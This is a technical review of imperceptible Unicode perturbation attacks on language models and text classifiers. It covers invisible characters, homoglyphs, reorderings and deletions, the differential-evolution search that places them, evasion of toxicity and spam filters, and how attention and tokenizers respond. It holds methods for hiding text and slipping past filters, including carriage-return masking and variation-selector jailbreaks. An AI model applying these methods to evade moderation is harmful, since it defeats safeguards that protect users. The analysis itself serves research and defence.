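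A carriage return could hide more text in such a file than a backspace could. If a line contains "Transfer refused", a carriage return and "Transfer approved", the terminal shows only "Transfer approved". BERT's clean-up and Moses both replace the carriage return with a space, so the model would read both statements with every word intact. Boucher and colleagues used only backspaces in their attacks on language models. TextAttack's documentation mentions carriage returns, but its code inserts only backspaces.

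## The four classes compared on the same models

Comparing the damage done by invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions requires testing all four on the same model with the same texts, because each changes the input differently. Boucher and colleagues did this in *Bad Characters*, released in 2021 and published at a security conference in 2022. Their classes and attack code have since become standard, and a September 2026 study of spam filters uses them.

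### Eight models and five tasks

Five of the models were open source, and Boucher and colleagues ran them on their own machines. The other three were commercial services.

| Task | Model | Texts | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-French translation | Facebook's Fairseq model | 500 | any different output |
| English-to-French translation | Google Translate | 20 | any different output |
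| English-to-French translation | Microsoft's translator | 20 | any different output |
| Toxicity | IBM's classifier (BERT) | 250 | a lower toxicity score |
| Toxicity | Google Perspective | 50 | a lower toxicity score |
| Entailment (does one sentence follow from another?) | Facebook's RoBERTa | 500, then 100 | any wrong label, then each of 3 chosen labels |
| Entity recognition | BERT-Large | 500 | each of 4 chosen labels |
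| Emotion (a form of sentiment analysis) | DistilBERT | 500 | each of 6 chosen labels |

The attacker could send a model any number of texts and read its outputs, but could not inspect its weights. For IBM's classifier and most of the entailment tests, the output included the probability of each label. Each test used one class of change, with a limit of zero to five changes per text.

The samples for the commercial translators have only 20 sentences because those services charge for use. The budget is a fixed number of changes regardless of text length, so it is a stronger attack on short inputs. All the inputs to commercial services were shorter than 50 characters. Five changes can reach most of the words in a text that short, but would leave many words in a long newspaper sentence intact.

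### How the search works

Differential evolution needs only a score for each output, so it suits an attacker who can't see inside the model. For one text, one class and one budget, it works like this:

1. Create 32 random candidates. A candidate is a list of numbers that fixes where each change goes and what it is.
2. Apply each candidate to the text, run the model and score the output.
3. For each candidate, pick three others, a, b and c, and build a rival. For each number in the list, either keep the candidate's own value or compute a + F × (b − c), where F is a constant between 0 and 2.
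4. Run the model on the rival's text. If the rival scores at least as well as the candidate, it takes the candidate's place.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to ten times and return the text with the best score.

Suppose the change is a single zero-width space, which a, b and c put at positions 12, 20 and 14. With F = 0.5, the rival puts it at 12 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 15. This arithmetic works well when nearby values have similar effects. But nearby positions in a text can have different effects, since position 15 may be inside a word and 16 after it, so the search is probably not much better than guessing at random and keeping the best guess.

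The printed algorithm has two errors, in both the paper and Boucher's thesis. It has b − b where the standard method has b − c, which would make the last term always zero. For targeted attacks, it keeps the outputs furthest from the target, contrary to the accompanying text. These errors are presumably in the write-up rather than in the experiments.

The scoring rule depends on the task. TextAttack's later version of the attack keeps the defaults of 32 candidates and ten rounds but offers seven scoring rules. With one, the search directly lowers a translation's BLEU score, and with others it raises the probability of a chosen label. In *Fact-Saboteurs*, the search lowered a BERT model's score for the correct answer.

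As described, the procedure runs the model 32 times at the start and 32 times in each of ten rounds, or 352 times in all. Altering a sentence took 432 seconds on average for the Fairseq translator, a little over a second per run, and 18 seconds for IBM's classifier. The Fairseq test needed 10,000 altered sentences (500 sentences, four classes and budgets of one to five), which would take a single machine 50 days. Boucher and colleagues had a cluster. They stopped at ten rounds because the scores settled quickly, and they allowed only three for the commercial translators.

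### Results by task

The table gives the best results that Boucher and colleagues report for the five open-source models.

| Model | Best result with up to five changes | Classes that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Fairseq translation | BLEU close to zero | all four |
| IBM toxicity | performance down by up to 75% | all except invisible characters |
| RoBERTa entailment, chosen label | 80.0% of attempts succeeded | all four |
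| BERT entity recognition, chosen label | 90.2% of attempts succeeded | all except invisible characters |
| DistilBERT emotion, chosen label | 79.2% of attempts succeeded | all except invisible characters |

Invisible characters failed against the three BERT-type models, most likely because BERT's tokenizer deletes them. In every other combination of class and model, Boucher and colleagues found that more changes did more damage. They conclude that one change significantly reduces the performance of vulnerable models and that three are enough to break most of them.

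The paper plots a curve for each class but gives numbers only for the best one, which it doesn't name. It is therefore good evidence that nearly every class works on nearly every model, but it gives little basis for ranking the classes. It names the best class in only two comparisons, both on the Fairseq translator, where reorderings caused the largest edit distance from the reference translation and slowed the model down the most.

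The success rates for chosen labels differ more than they appear to. In the entailment test, the attacker tried for each of the three labels, including the one the model already gives. Boucher and colleagues point out that a third of the attempts therefore succeed with no changes. If those attempts kept succeeding, an overall rate of 80.0% means the attack worked in 70% of the cases where it had to change the label. With six emotions, a sixth of the attempts succeed with no changes, and the same calculation lowers 79.2% to 75%.

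The entity recogniser's 90.2% is even harder to interpret. An attempt counted as a success if at least one token in the sentence received the chosen label, so a sentence that already mentions a person can succeed for "person" without any attack. Changes that break words into more tokens also create more chances for the chosen label to appear. The figure therefore doesn't show that entity recognition is the most vulnerable of the tasks.

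The problem with BLEU is that it can't fall below zero. The Fairseq model averages under 40 even on unaltered sentences. In the example about the father, the score was 1.9 with three or four invisible characters and 0.9 with five. Once every class has pushed the score close to zero, the scores are too similar to compare, so only the results for one or two changes could show which class does more harm.

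The introduction to *Bad Characters* describes untargeted attacks as reducing performance to near zero on all eight models. That description fits the translation results, but IBM's classifier, which lost up to 75%, kept a good deal of its performance.

### What one change contains

The main objection to comparing the classes at equal budgets is that one change can inject anywhere from one character to ten. The table shows what five changes add to the stored text and what remains of them after BERT's clean-up.

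| Class | Code points added | Bytes added | After BERT's clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 5 | 15 | nothing |
| Homoglyphs (Cyrillic) | 0 | 5 | 5 foreign letters |
| Deletions | 10 | 10 | 5 extra letters |
| Reorderings | 50 | 150 | letters in the wrong order after 5 swaps |

The extra code points could explain both leads that reorderings had. The Fairseq translator's Moses tokenizer probably keeps the direction controls as separate symbols, as it does the zero-width space. Each swap would then give the model about ten unknown tokens, while a deletion would give it none, because Moses removes the backspace. A longer input takes longer to process and often produces a longer output, which increases the edit distance even if the translation is otherwise no worse. Comparing one swap with ten invisible characters around the same two letters could separate the effect of the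 changed order from that of the extra code points, but Boucher and colleagues did not run this test.

RoBERTa has the same problem, and its severity depends on how many bytes the tokenizer merges. If the tokenizer merges none, one swap adds 30 tokens and one zero-width space adds three.

The objection is much weaker for the three BERT-type models. After the clean-up, one unit of budget is roughly one spelling mistake in each of the three classes that still work: a foreign letter for homoglyphs, a swapped pair for reorderings, and an extra letter for deletions. These models are therefore the best place to compare the three classes on equal terms. Only homoglyphs are likely to create unknown tokens there, since the other two classes leave ordinary Latin letters. If the curves for the three classes are close together, unknown tokens can't be the main cause of the damage.

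That inference relies on BERT's published code, since Boucher and colleagues recorded only the models' outputs. Two classes can lower a score by the same amount while altering the input in different ways, so the results can't confirm their account of how each class changes the embeddings.

### The best of 352 tries

The search reports the most harmful text it found, so the results describe what a persistent attacker can achieve, not what a typical change does. If a random change succeeds with probability q and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

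1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With n = 352 tries, an attacker has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once if a change works once in 200 tries on average, and a 97% chance if it works once in 100. A class of changes that does little harm on average could therefore look highly damaging in these tests.

The search also covers the classes unequally, because there are many more possible deletions. In "You are a coward and a fool.", there are 87 ways to insert one zero-width character and 27 ways to swap two neighbours, but 2,726 ways to insert a decoy and a backspace. A search of 352 runs could try all the swaps and invisible characters, but only a fraction of the deletions. At a budget of one, the search may therefore understate deletions more than the other classes.

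Boucher and colleagues call their results a lower bound, because a longer search would find even worse texts. That is true of the harm an attacker can do, but the results are closer to an upper bound on the average harm of a random change.

There is some evidence that random changes are harmful too. Boucher writes that when the team made examples by hand, the first or second random attempt usually achieved the goal, particularly against classifiers. This observation is informal and has no figures, but it would put q closer to a half than to 1%.

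The label-only entailment test supports the same conclusion. When the attacker could see the chosen label but not its probability, 79.6% of attempts succeeded, compared with 80.0% with probabilities. A label alone doesn't show which failed attempt came closest, so the search is nearly random until its first success. The similar success rates suggest that successful changes are common enough to find by chance.

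Finally, Boucher and colleagues gave Microsoft's translator the altered sentences that the search had produced for Google Translate, and vice versa. They describe the sentences as meaningfully effective against the other service too. Because the search had not tuned the changes to the second service, this test is a fairer measure of ordinary harm than the main results are. But it used only 20 short sentences, and it can't show whether the two services share a tokenizer weakness or whether any translator would have trouble with such text.

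### The same changes in every word

Applying a fixed recipe to the whole text is the cleanest way to avoid the problem of the worst positions. Boucher did this in a separate experiment on search engines, and this time published a figure for each kind of change. Search engines match words against an index, so the experiment doesn't measure effects on embeddings, but it does test whether changes within each of the four classes have similar effects.

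The experiment used articles from Simple Wikipedia, a version of Wikipedia in plain English. Boucher put altered copies of 100 articles on a website and searched Google and Bing for each article by its normal title. Because Elasticsearch is open source, the test there covered all 224,219 articles. The table gives the percentage of indexed articles that did not appear on the first page of results.

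| Change to the article | Google | Bing | Elasticsearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Zero-width space between all characters | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Zero-width non-joiner between all characters | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Zero-width joiner between all characters | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Random homoglyph for each character | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversed text after a right-to-left override | 100 | 79 | 100 |
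| X and a backspace | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| X and a delete character | 96 | 71 | 100 |

Google ignored two invisible characters and failed completely on the third. The difference within this class is as large as any difference between classes, so a result for "invisible characters" depends on which ones the attacker uses. Bing indexed fewer pages, so its figures are less precise.

### Spam filters in 2026

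*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* compares invisible characters, homoglyphs and reorderings, but not deletions, on 17 spam detectors. The detectors are seven models from Hugging Face, seven models that the researchers trained, and three phone apps.

The researchers checked delivery with ten messages of each kind. Invisible characters and homoglyphs passed, but reorderings failed because the messaging app on the sender's phone corrupted the control character while the message was being written. A spammer who submits messages through a bulk-sending service might therefore get a different result. The researchers used one SIM card in one country and list other carriers and phones as future work.

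The table shows the percentage of spam messages that the Hugging Face models and the apps caught. The first column lists the people who published the models.

| Detector | Clean | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs | Reorderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mariagrandury, RoBERTa | 99.7 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.9 |
| mariagrandury, DistilBERT | 97.7 | 91.3 | 31.9 | 39.0 |
| satish860 | 96.4 | 88.3 | 36.0 | 35.7 |
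| Ngadou, BERT | 94.1 | 90.6 | 67.9 | 52.8 |
| sureshs, DistilBERT | 92.9 | 80.6 | 27.6 | 32.7 |
| wesleytian, BERT | 85.2 | 65.6 | 33.2 | 36.0 |
| mrm8488, small BERT | 78.3 | 55.6 | 70.9 | 68.6 |
| Mezo (Android app) | 89.6 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 31.7 |
| VeroSMS (iPhone app) | 79.3 | 46.3 | 40.4 | 36.7 |
| SMS Shield (iPhone app) | 78.5 | 45.2 | 42.7 | 32.6 |

RoBERTa, whose byte-level tokenizer keeps every character, collapses under all three classes. The other six models lose an average of 12 points under invisible characters, 46 under homoglyphs and 47 under reorderings. Boucher and colleagues found the same pattern, except that their BERT-type models lost nothing to invisible characters, while these models lose between 3 and 23 points. If the tokenizers deleted every added character, there would be no loss, so the attack may have included invisible characters that the tokenizers keep, or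 its code may have altered the messages in some other way.

The small BERT model behaves differently from the rest. Homoglyphs lowered its detection rate by only 7 points, and inserting visible extra letters into spam keywords raised it from 78.3% to 89.0%. The model probably associates strange spelling with spam, in which case altering more words makes the spam easier to detect.

The reordering figures for the phone apps are puzzling because the control character didn't survive sending, so the apps can't have received the reordered messages as intended. They may have received corrupted text, which would be a different attack.

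The results for the researchers' own models show how much the vocabulary matters.

| Model | Vocabulary | Clean | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs | Reorderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | word pieces | 99.0 | 94.9 | 41.3 | 86.5 |
| fastText | words and parts of words | 96.9 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 14,000 words | 93.9 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| CNN (a convolutional network) | 14,000 words | 85.5 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
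| Support vector machine | words | 76.8 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| LightGBM | words | 62.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Random forest | words | 61.7 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The class of alteration makes practically no difference to the models that use whole words, because an altered word is missing from their word list however the attacker altered it. Only BERT, which uses word pieces, gets a different result for each class. Invisible characters do the least harm, misordered Latin letters do more, and foreign letters do by far the most, as one would expect if the text is cleaned up first.

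The LSTM and the CNN used the same vocabulary and unknown token, and both read at most 50 tokens of a message, yet the LSTM lost about 22 points and the CNN 53. So the damage from unknown tokens depends heavily on the model, even when the tokenizer is identical.

These percentages need some caution. The researchers report a test sample of 300 spam messages, but some of their percentages, such as 84.95%, are impossible with 300 messages and fit 392. The sample also doesn't look random. RoBERTa caught 99.7% of it but only 68.2% of the 5,000 spam messages in the main test, while the random forest caught 61.7% of the sample and 86.5% of the main test. Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. The researchers also don't state how many changes they made to each message. The identical figures for the word-based models would make sense if the researchers altered nearly every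 word, which would be a far heavier attack than five changes.

### Training on one class and testing on another

The same researchers retrained their BERT model on altered spam to see whether resistance to one class carries over to others. They trained one version on examples of every attack in the study and the other on only two attacks, invisible characters and visible extra letters in keywords.

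| BERT model | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs | Reorderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered spam in training | 94.9 | 41.3 | 86.5 |
| Trained on invisible characters and extra letters | 98.7 | 79.7 | 94.2 |
| Trained on every attack | 94.6 | 99.5 | 98.2 |

The model trained on two attacks is 4 points behind on reorderings and 20 points behind on homoglyphs. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* attributes the larger gap to the foreign alphabets, which neither training attack contains. That seems right, because if the tokenizer deletes the control characters, a reordered word is a misspelling in Latin letters, much like the words with extra letters in training.

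On invisible characters, the model trained on two attacks beats the one trained on everything by 4 points, which makes sense only as variation between training runs. The 4-point gap in the other direction on reorderings may also be chance, but a 20-point gap is too large to explain this way.

Combining detectors with different vocabularies also helped. The researchers combined fastText, the LSTM and the BERT model trained on two attacks, and flagged a message if any of the three did. This rule caught 88.6% of the spam with homoglyphs. Requiring two of the three to agree caught 48.6%, and requiring all three caught 20.6%, so at least two detectors missed the same message in just over half of cases. The first rule also flagged 2.94% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.82% for the BERT model trained on every attack.

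## How attention responds to unknown tokens

In 2021 Boucher and colleagues did not identify the cause of the damage, which they said differs from model to model. They expected attention-based models to treat tokens differently when unknown tokens surround them, but neither their paper nor Boucher's thesis tests this. They ran five of their eight models on their own machines and could have recorded the attention weights there, but they limited themselves to what an outside attacker can observe.

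The attention formula makes some difference almost certain, so what matters is its size and whether it does any harm.

### What the formula implies

The score that token i gives to token j is qᵢ · kⱼ / √d. If a word gives one neighbour a score of 2 and another a score of 1, the exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. An unknown token with a score of 1 adds another 2.72 to the sum, and the weights become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

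| Unknown tokens added | Score of each | Neighbour with score 2 | Neighbour with score 1 | All unknown tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| one | −2 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| one | 1 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| one | 4 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| ten | 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

In every row, one neighbour has about 2.7 times the weight of the other, because an unknown token changes only the softmax denominator, which is the same for both. The last row is relevant to reorderings, where a single swap adds ten control characters. If each becomes an unknown token with an ordinary score, together they still receive most of the weight.

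Those ten tokens would also be nearly identical when they enter the first layer, because they share one embedding and differ only in position. Later layers add information from the surrounding words, which may allow the model to infer what kind of word is missing.

*Generating and Exploiting Large-scale Pseudo Training Data for Zero Pronoun Resolution* (2016) dealt with this shared embedding before *Bad Characters* did. In its example, "weather" and "pleasant" are both outside the vocabulary, so the model receives "The unknown today is not as unknown as the unknown of yesterday" and cannot distinguish the two words. Its remedy is to number the unknown words within each text, so "weather" becomes unknown 1 both times and "pleasant" becomes unknown 2. This would keep two words with homoglyphs distinct, but it wouldn't give the model the meaning of either.

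The fixed ratio between the two neighbours holds only in the first layer, and only if their positions stay the same. Let wᵢ be the weight that token i gives to the unknown token and v* the unknown token's value. The output for token i is then (1 − wᵢ)zᵢ + wᵢv*, and the second layer computes its queries and keys from such mixtures. If W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce them, the new score between tokens i and j, multiplied by √d, is

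(1 − wᵢ)(1 − wⱼ)(W_Q zᵢ)·(W_K zⱼ) + (1 − wᵢ)wⱼ(W_Q zᵢ)·(W_K v*) + wᵢ(1 − wⱼ)(W_Q v*)·(W_K zⱼ) + wᵢwⱼ(W_Q v*)·(W_K v*)

When both weights are 0.21, the four terms have factors of 0.62, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.04. Only the 0.62 term would exist without the unknown token, so its presence changes the score between two undamaged words. The effect is smaller in real models, which add each token's earlier vector back after every attention step. They also pass each vector through a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

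### Replacing a word

Putting a homoglyph that BERT's vocabulary lacks into a one-token word can turn the word into the unknown token without moving the other tokens. In the example with weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, suppose the last token is an ordinary word with value v, and the unknown token that replaces it has value v* and the same score. The weights stay the same, but the output changes by 0.21(v* − v). If the unknown token gets a lower score, the other two words gain weight, up to the 0.73 and 0.27 they would have without it.

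In *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) compared deleting a word and replacing it with the unknown token to evaluate methods that explain a classifier's decisions. The usual test deletes a word and measures how much the prediction changes, but deletion also shifts the positions of later words and leaves unnatural text. They therefore proposed replacing the word instead. In their example, "metric" gives "amazing" an attention weight of 0.07. Deleting "is" raised that weight to 0.12, while replacing "is" with the unknown token raised it only to 0.08.

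If these weights came from a single attention computation, rescaling alone could explain the rise to 0.12 only if "is" had held roughly 40% of the weight. Mylonas and colleagues point instead to the positions, since deleting "is" puts "metric" and "amazing" side by side. Replacing "is" with an unknown token keeps them apart, and the small rise that remains is about what the formula predicts if the unknown token has a slightly lower score than "is".

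This is one weight in one sentence, rounded to two decimals, from a paper whose experiments used BERT and DistilBERT classifiers. If the pattern is general, the remaining words give each other almost the same weight as before, which counts against a strong version of the 2021 expectation. Replacing a word would then do harm mostly because the word is lost. Mylonas and colleagues assume that the unknown token has no influence of its own, but they don't test this.

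Models vary a lot in how much losing a word affects their predictions. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, replaced the prepositions before a target word with newlines. The probability of the target word fell by an average of 0.012 in Llama 3.2 1B, 0.028 in GPT-2 and 0.088 in OPT-1.3B. Their repeated runs differed by up to a factor of two, much less than the sevenfold gap between Llama and OPT. Part of that gap may arise because lower initial probabilities have less room to fall. A newline also carries meaning, and Dangal and Shakya write that a rare token from outside the vocabulary would have been a cleaner substitute.

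### Inserting an extra token

An invisible character between words can add an unknown token without removing anything. The best measurements of how insertion affects attention use ordinary tokens instead of unknown ones. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put a long string of slashes between a model's general instructions and a maths question. They compared the average first-layer attention weight of each original token with and without the slashes. The original tokens' weights fell, mostly where they had been highest, and each slash had a weight close to zero. Multiplying all the original weights by the same factor below one would produce this pattern, because the largest weights would fall the most.

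Shi and colleagues write the new attention output as λ times the old output plus a bias, which is the equation for a stray token with λ = 1 − w and a bias of w v*, where w is now the combined weight of all the slashes. The models' answers got slightly better even though the question received less weight. For two sets of competition problems, the table gives the percentage of correct answers without the slashes, averaged over five runs, and the change in percentage points with them.

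| Model | MATH-500, clean | Change with slashes | AIME 2024, clean | Change with slashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.9 | +2.0 | 14.4 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.3 | +2.3 | 23.1 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 52.7 | +0.4 | 3.2 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 39.5 | +2.6 | 7.8 | +4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8 | +0.3 | 7.9 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.3 | +0.4 | 17.6 | +5.2 |

Gains of 0.2 to 0.4 points could easily be chance, and Shi and colleagues report that the result depends on the length, type and position of the string. Still, scores did not drop in any of the twelve comparisons, so taking some weight away from the original tokens evidently does no harm in itself.

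The effect of an extra token also depends on its content, its position, or both. Dangal and Shakya inserted commas at clause boundaries and, for comparison, the same number of random content words at random places. In GPT-2, the commas lowered the probability of a word 80 tokens later by 0.007, and the random words lowered it by 0.029. Because the two conditions differ in both token and position, the experiment can't separate their effects.

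Slashes, commas and content words all have well-trained embeddings. None of these experiments inserted an unknown token, which may have a much higher score or a more disruptive value. Pajola and Conti's evidence that unknown tokens do harm by themselves came from recurrent networks, so it doesn't settle how attention behaves. The effect of an extra unknown token on an attention-based model is therefore still inferred from the formula.

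### Undertrained tokens

A byte-level tokenizer has no unknown token, but its vocabulary can include tokens that almost never appeared in the model's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls these under-trained tokens, and uses "untrained" only for those that clearly never appeared there. They exist because developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, on a smaller collection of text. A string that is common in that collection gets its own token even if it is almost absent from the model's training data.

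Such entries are also known as glitch tokens. The most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which produced bizarre answers from GPT-2 and GPT-J. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), glitch tokens often have embeddings that are unusually short or in odd places, and they can cause repetitive or unrelated output. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they tend to cluster together in the embedding space. This clustering would make different strings look alike to the model, which is a milder form of the problem with the unknown token.

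In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) compared attention weights for glitch tokens and normal tokens. They asked Llama 2 to repeat each of the 32,000 entries in its vocabulary and counted the 6,425 it failed on as glitch tokens. They then recorded the model's internal values for the failed prompts and for the same number of prompts with normal tokens. The attention weights for normal tokens clustered at low values, while those for glitch tokens were scattered. In a Qwen model, the weights were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and concentrated between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. In a Mistral model, typical weights were about 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens.

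In Llama 2, the gap between the two groups was larger in later layers, roughly 19 to 31. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small disturbance grows as it passes through the network, which is plausible given how the second-layer scores change. But they grouped the tokens by whether the model failed, so the comparison would include any internal difference between failure and success, whether or not it caused the failure.

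*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models by asking each model to repeat the string, spell it and count its characters. Between 11.86% and 19.50% of the entries failed at least one test. This is a broad definition of a bad token, since 15% to 29% of the failures involved only the counting, which models can get wrong even for familiar words. The researchers then searched for a sequence of good tokens that spells the same text as each bad token. Substituting these sequences repaired 85.10% of the bad tokens on average.

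The swap leaves the text unchanged, so it is a fairly clean test of how a bad token affects its surroundings. Tang and colleagues placed bad tokens in longer passages and measured how well the models predicted the next 32 tokens. The swap reduced the prediction error on those same 32 tokens by 3.8% on average. Answers to questions about normal tokens next to the bad one changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

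This is the closest thing to a test of the 2021 expectation, and the effect on neighbouring tokens is small. Even the 3.8% may not come from a disturbance of the neighbours. "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, is a single bad token in one of the models. That model described a fort-building game instead, and that error alone would make the rest of a passage about icons harder to predict.

### Splitting a word

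The repair splits a word, and invisible characters do much of their damage the same way. Tang and colleagues found that splitting can help or hurt, depending on the pieces. In a preliminary experiment, they deleted the merge rules that create the bad tokens, which also broke up good tokens that depend on the same rules. Qwen3.8-27B then received "Infrastructure" as three tokens instead of one and failed the tests on it. After the deletions, 6.48% of Qwen's good tokens and 9.73% of Llama-3.1-8B's failed at least one test.

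Undoing only the last merge of each bad token repaired 38% to 44% of the bad tokens in three models. Choosing the best pieces for each token individually repaired 85% to 89%. Both methods kept the same letters, so the choice of pieces accounts for the whole difference.

These results measure repeating, spelling and counting rather than understanding. A model that miscounts the letters of "Infrastructure" may still interpret the word correctly, and large models can often rebuild a word from its fragments. An invisible character inside a word both splits it and leaves something between the pieces. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving the same model "money", then "mon" and "ey", then those two pieces with an unknown token between them, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

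### Why attention weights don't show the cause

A token can receive a large attention weight and still have little influence, because the model multiplies the weight by the token's value vector. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) discusses the end-of-sentence marker, which can receive a lot of attention during translation. An earlier analysis found that the value vectors of such closing tokens are almost zero. Attending to them lets the model skip the source sentence and rely more on the translation so far when it chooses the next word. If an unknown token's value vector were also near zero, the token would add almost nothing even at a weight of 0.8, but it would shrink what the other tokens contribute.

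Different attention weights can also give the same output. If three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Real values are vectors of many numbers, but Mylonas and colleagues cite a proof that the same ambiguity arises once a text has more tokens than each vector has numbers. The smaller BERT model uses vectors of 64 numbers in each of its parallel attention computations, so a paragraph of more than 64 tokens is enough.

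Dangal and Shakya tried to change the attention weights directly by adding a constant of up to 2 to the score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark in four small models. They expected this to help the models use earlier text better. At a distance of five tokens, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B did not improve significantly. Llama 3.2 3B got worse by up to 5 percentage points, though in only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero.

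The experiment is weaker than it looks. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so in a single softmax the weight on these tokens would rise by only about 20% only if they already had around 80% of the weight, which is unlikely. The reported average may include other tokens or attention computations that barely responded. Dangal and Shakya also didn't check the weights at the longer distances where they looked for a benefit.

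Attention fades faster with distance in Llama 3.2 1B than in OPT-1.3B, and Llama retrieves facts less well, scoring 58.5% against OPT's 84.0% at 80 tokens. The paper also argues that the rate of fading fails to predict how well a model retrieves a fact, and gives these two models as its best evidence, but their results are consistent with that relationship.

Changes to the feed-forward networks give better evidence that the cause can lie outside the attention weights. Zhang and colleagues moved the feed-forward values for glitch tokens into the range seen with normal tokens, and report that this repaired 50.06% of them on average in five models. Tang and colleagues tested the same method more strictly on ten models and found a success rate of 24.63%. Even at the lower rate, the method corrects many wrong outputs without directly editing any attention weight.

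Dangal and Shakya recommend activation patching, which suits the question about unknown tokens well. A researcher runs the clean and altered texts through the same model, copies one internal vector from the clean run into the altered run, and checks whether the model gives the right answer again. When the unknown token has replaced a word, copying the vector at that position would restore the lost word, while copying only the neighbouring vectors would undo any disturbance to them. If copying the neighbours' first-layer vectors were enough to bring back the right answer, that would support the 2021 expectation.

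## Large language models whose tokenizers have no unknown token

The tokenizers of the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models fall back on bytes, so a character outside the vocabulary still reaches the model as a few byte tokens, whereas some of the classifiers that Boucher and colleagues attacked could lose a whole word to the unknown token. In these large language models, an altered letter can still break a word into fragments, and an invisible character can put meaningless tokens between them. The damage then depends on how well the model can reconstruct the word.

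### Byte pieces and rare tokens

A tokenizer with no unknown token can split a character into several tokens instead. Variation selectors, the invisible characters that choose between styles of a symbol, are an example. Unicode has 256 of them. The 16 older ones (U+FE00 to U+FE0F) take three bytes each in UTF-8, and the 240 later ones (U+E0100 to U+E01EF) take four. According to *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025), the tokenizer of Llama 3.1 turns more than 90% of the selectors into three tokens each, and the other tokenizers in the comparison turn more than 90% of them into four.

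The later selectors begin with the bytes F3 and A0. Their third byte is one of four values (84 to 87), and only the last byte varies widely. A tokenizer that splits such a selector into four tokens has merged none of its bytes. Llama 3.1 must have a single token for two of the bytes, probably F3 and A0, which also begin the tag characters in flag emoji.

Each of these byte tokens has its own row in the embedding table, but represents only a fragment of a character. The byte A0, for instance, is the second of the two bytes that encode à. Tokenizers normally merge those two bytes because à is common, so A0 appears as a separate token almost only in rare characters, and its vector gets little training. Among look-alike characters, the Cyrillic а often has its own token because the training text contains plenty of Russian, while the bold mathematical seven (U+1D7D5) takes four bytes and is more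 likely to be split into several tokens.

The word "money" with a space is normally a single token. If an attacker puts a four-token selector after each of the five letters and the space, the model receives about 30 tokens, of which 24 are noise. With three selectors per character, it receives about 78, of which 72 are noise. Every letter of "money" is still present as a token.

### How early layers rebuild words from fragments

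Models routinely have to reassemble words, because their vocabularies contain many words only in parts. Researchers call this detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

The embeddings of the pieces lack much of the meaning of a word that is split into them. Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, give the example of "palatable", which is split into "pal", "at" and "able". They added frequent medical words to the vocabularies of eight models and compared ways of choosing the new embeddings. With the original tokenization, the models averaged 66.5% on medical benchmarks. Averaging the pieces' embeddings gave 60.8%, only slightly better than the 57.5% from random values. Training each new embedding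 to have the same effect on later tokens as the sequence of pieces gave 64.6%. Most of what the model knows about these words therefore seems to come from its layers.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the layer at which the vector of a split word's last piece comes to represent the whole word. They took words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B, such as "cats", and split them at random into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they found the row of the embedding table closest to the vector of the last piece. By layer 15 of 32, the closest row was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases, and for 93.2% of the words this happened in at least one layer.

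The match rate peaked at only about 40% when the words contained a typing error (two swapped letters, a missing letter or an extra one). Without their control characters, reorderings leave swapped letters and deletions leave extra ones, so this test is closer to those attacks than splitting a correctly spelled word is.

Words that always have several tokens have no row to match, so Kaplan and colleagues copied the last token's vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated 64% of the words correctly, but for 22.6% of them no layer's vector worked. To test which part of the network supplies the word, they removed the roughly 5% of feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word. This cut the match rate for split words from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of outputs at random hardly changed it.

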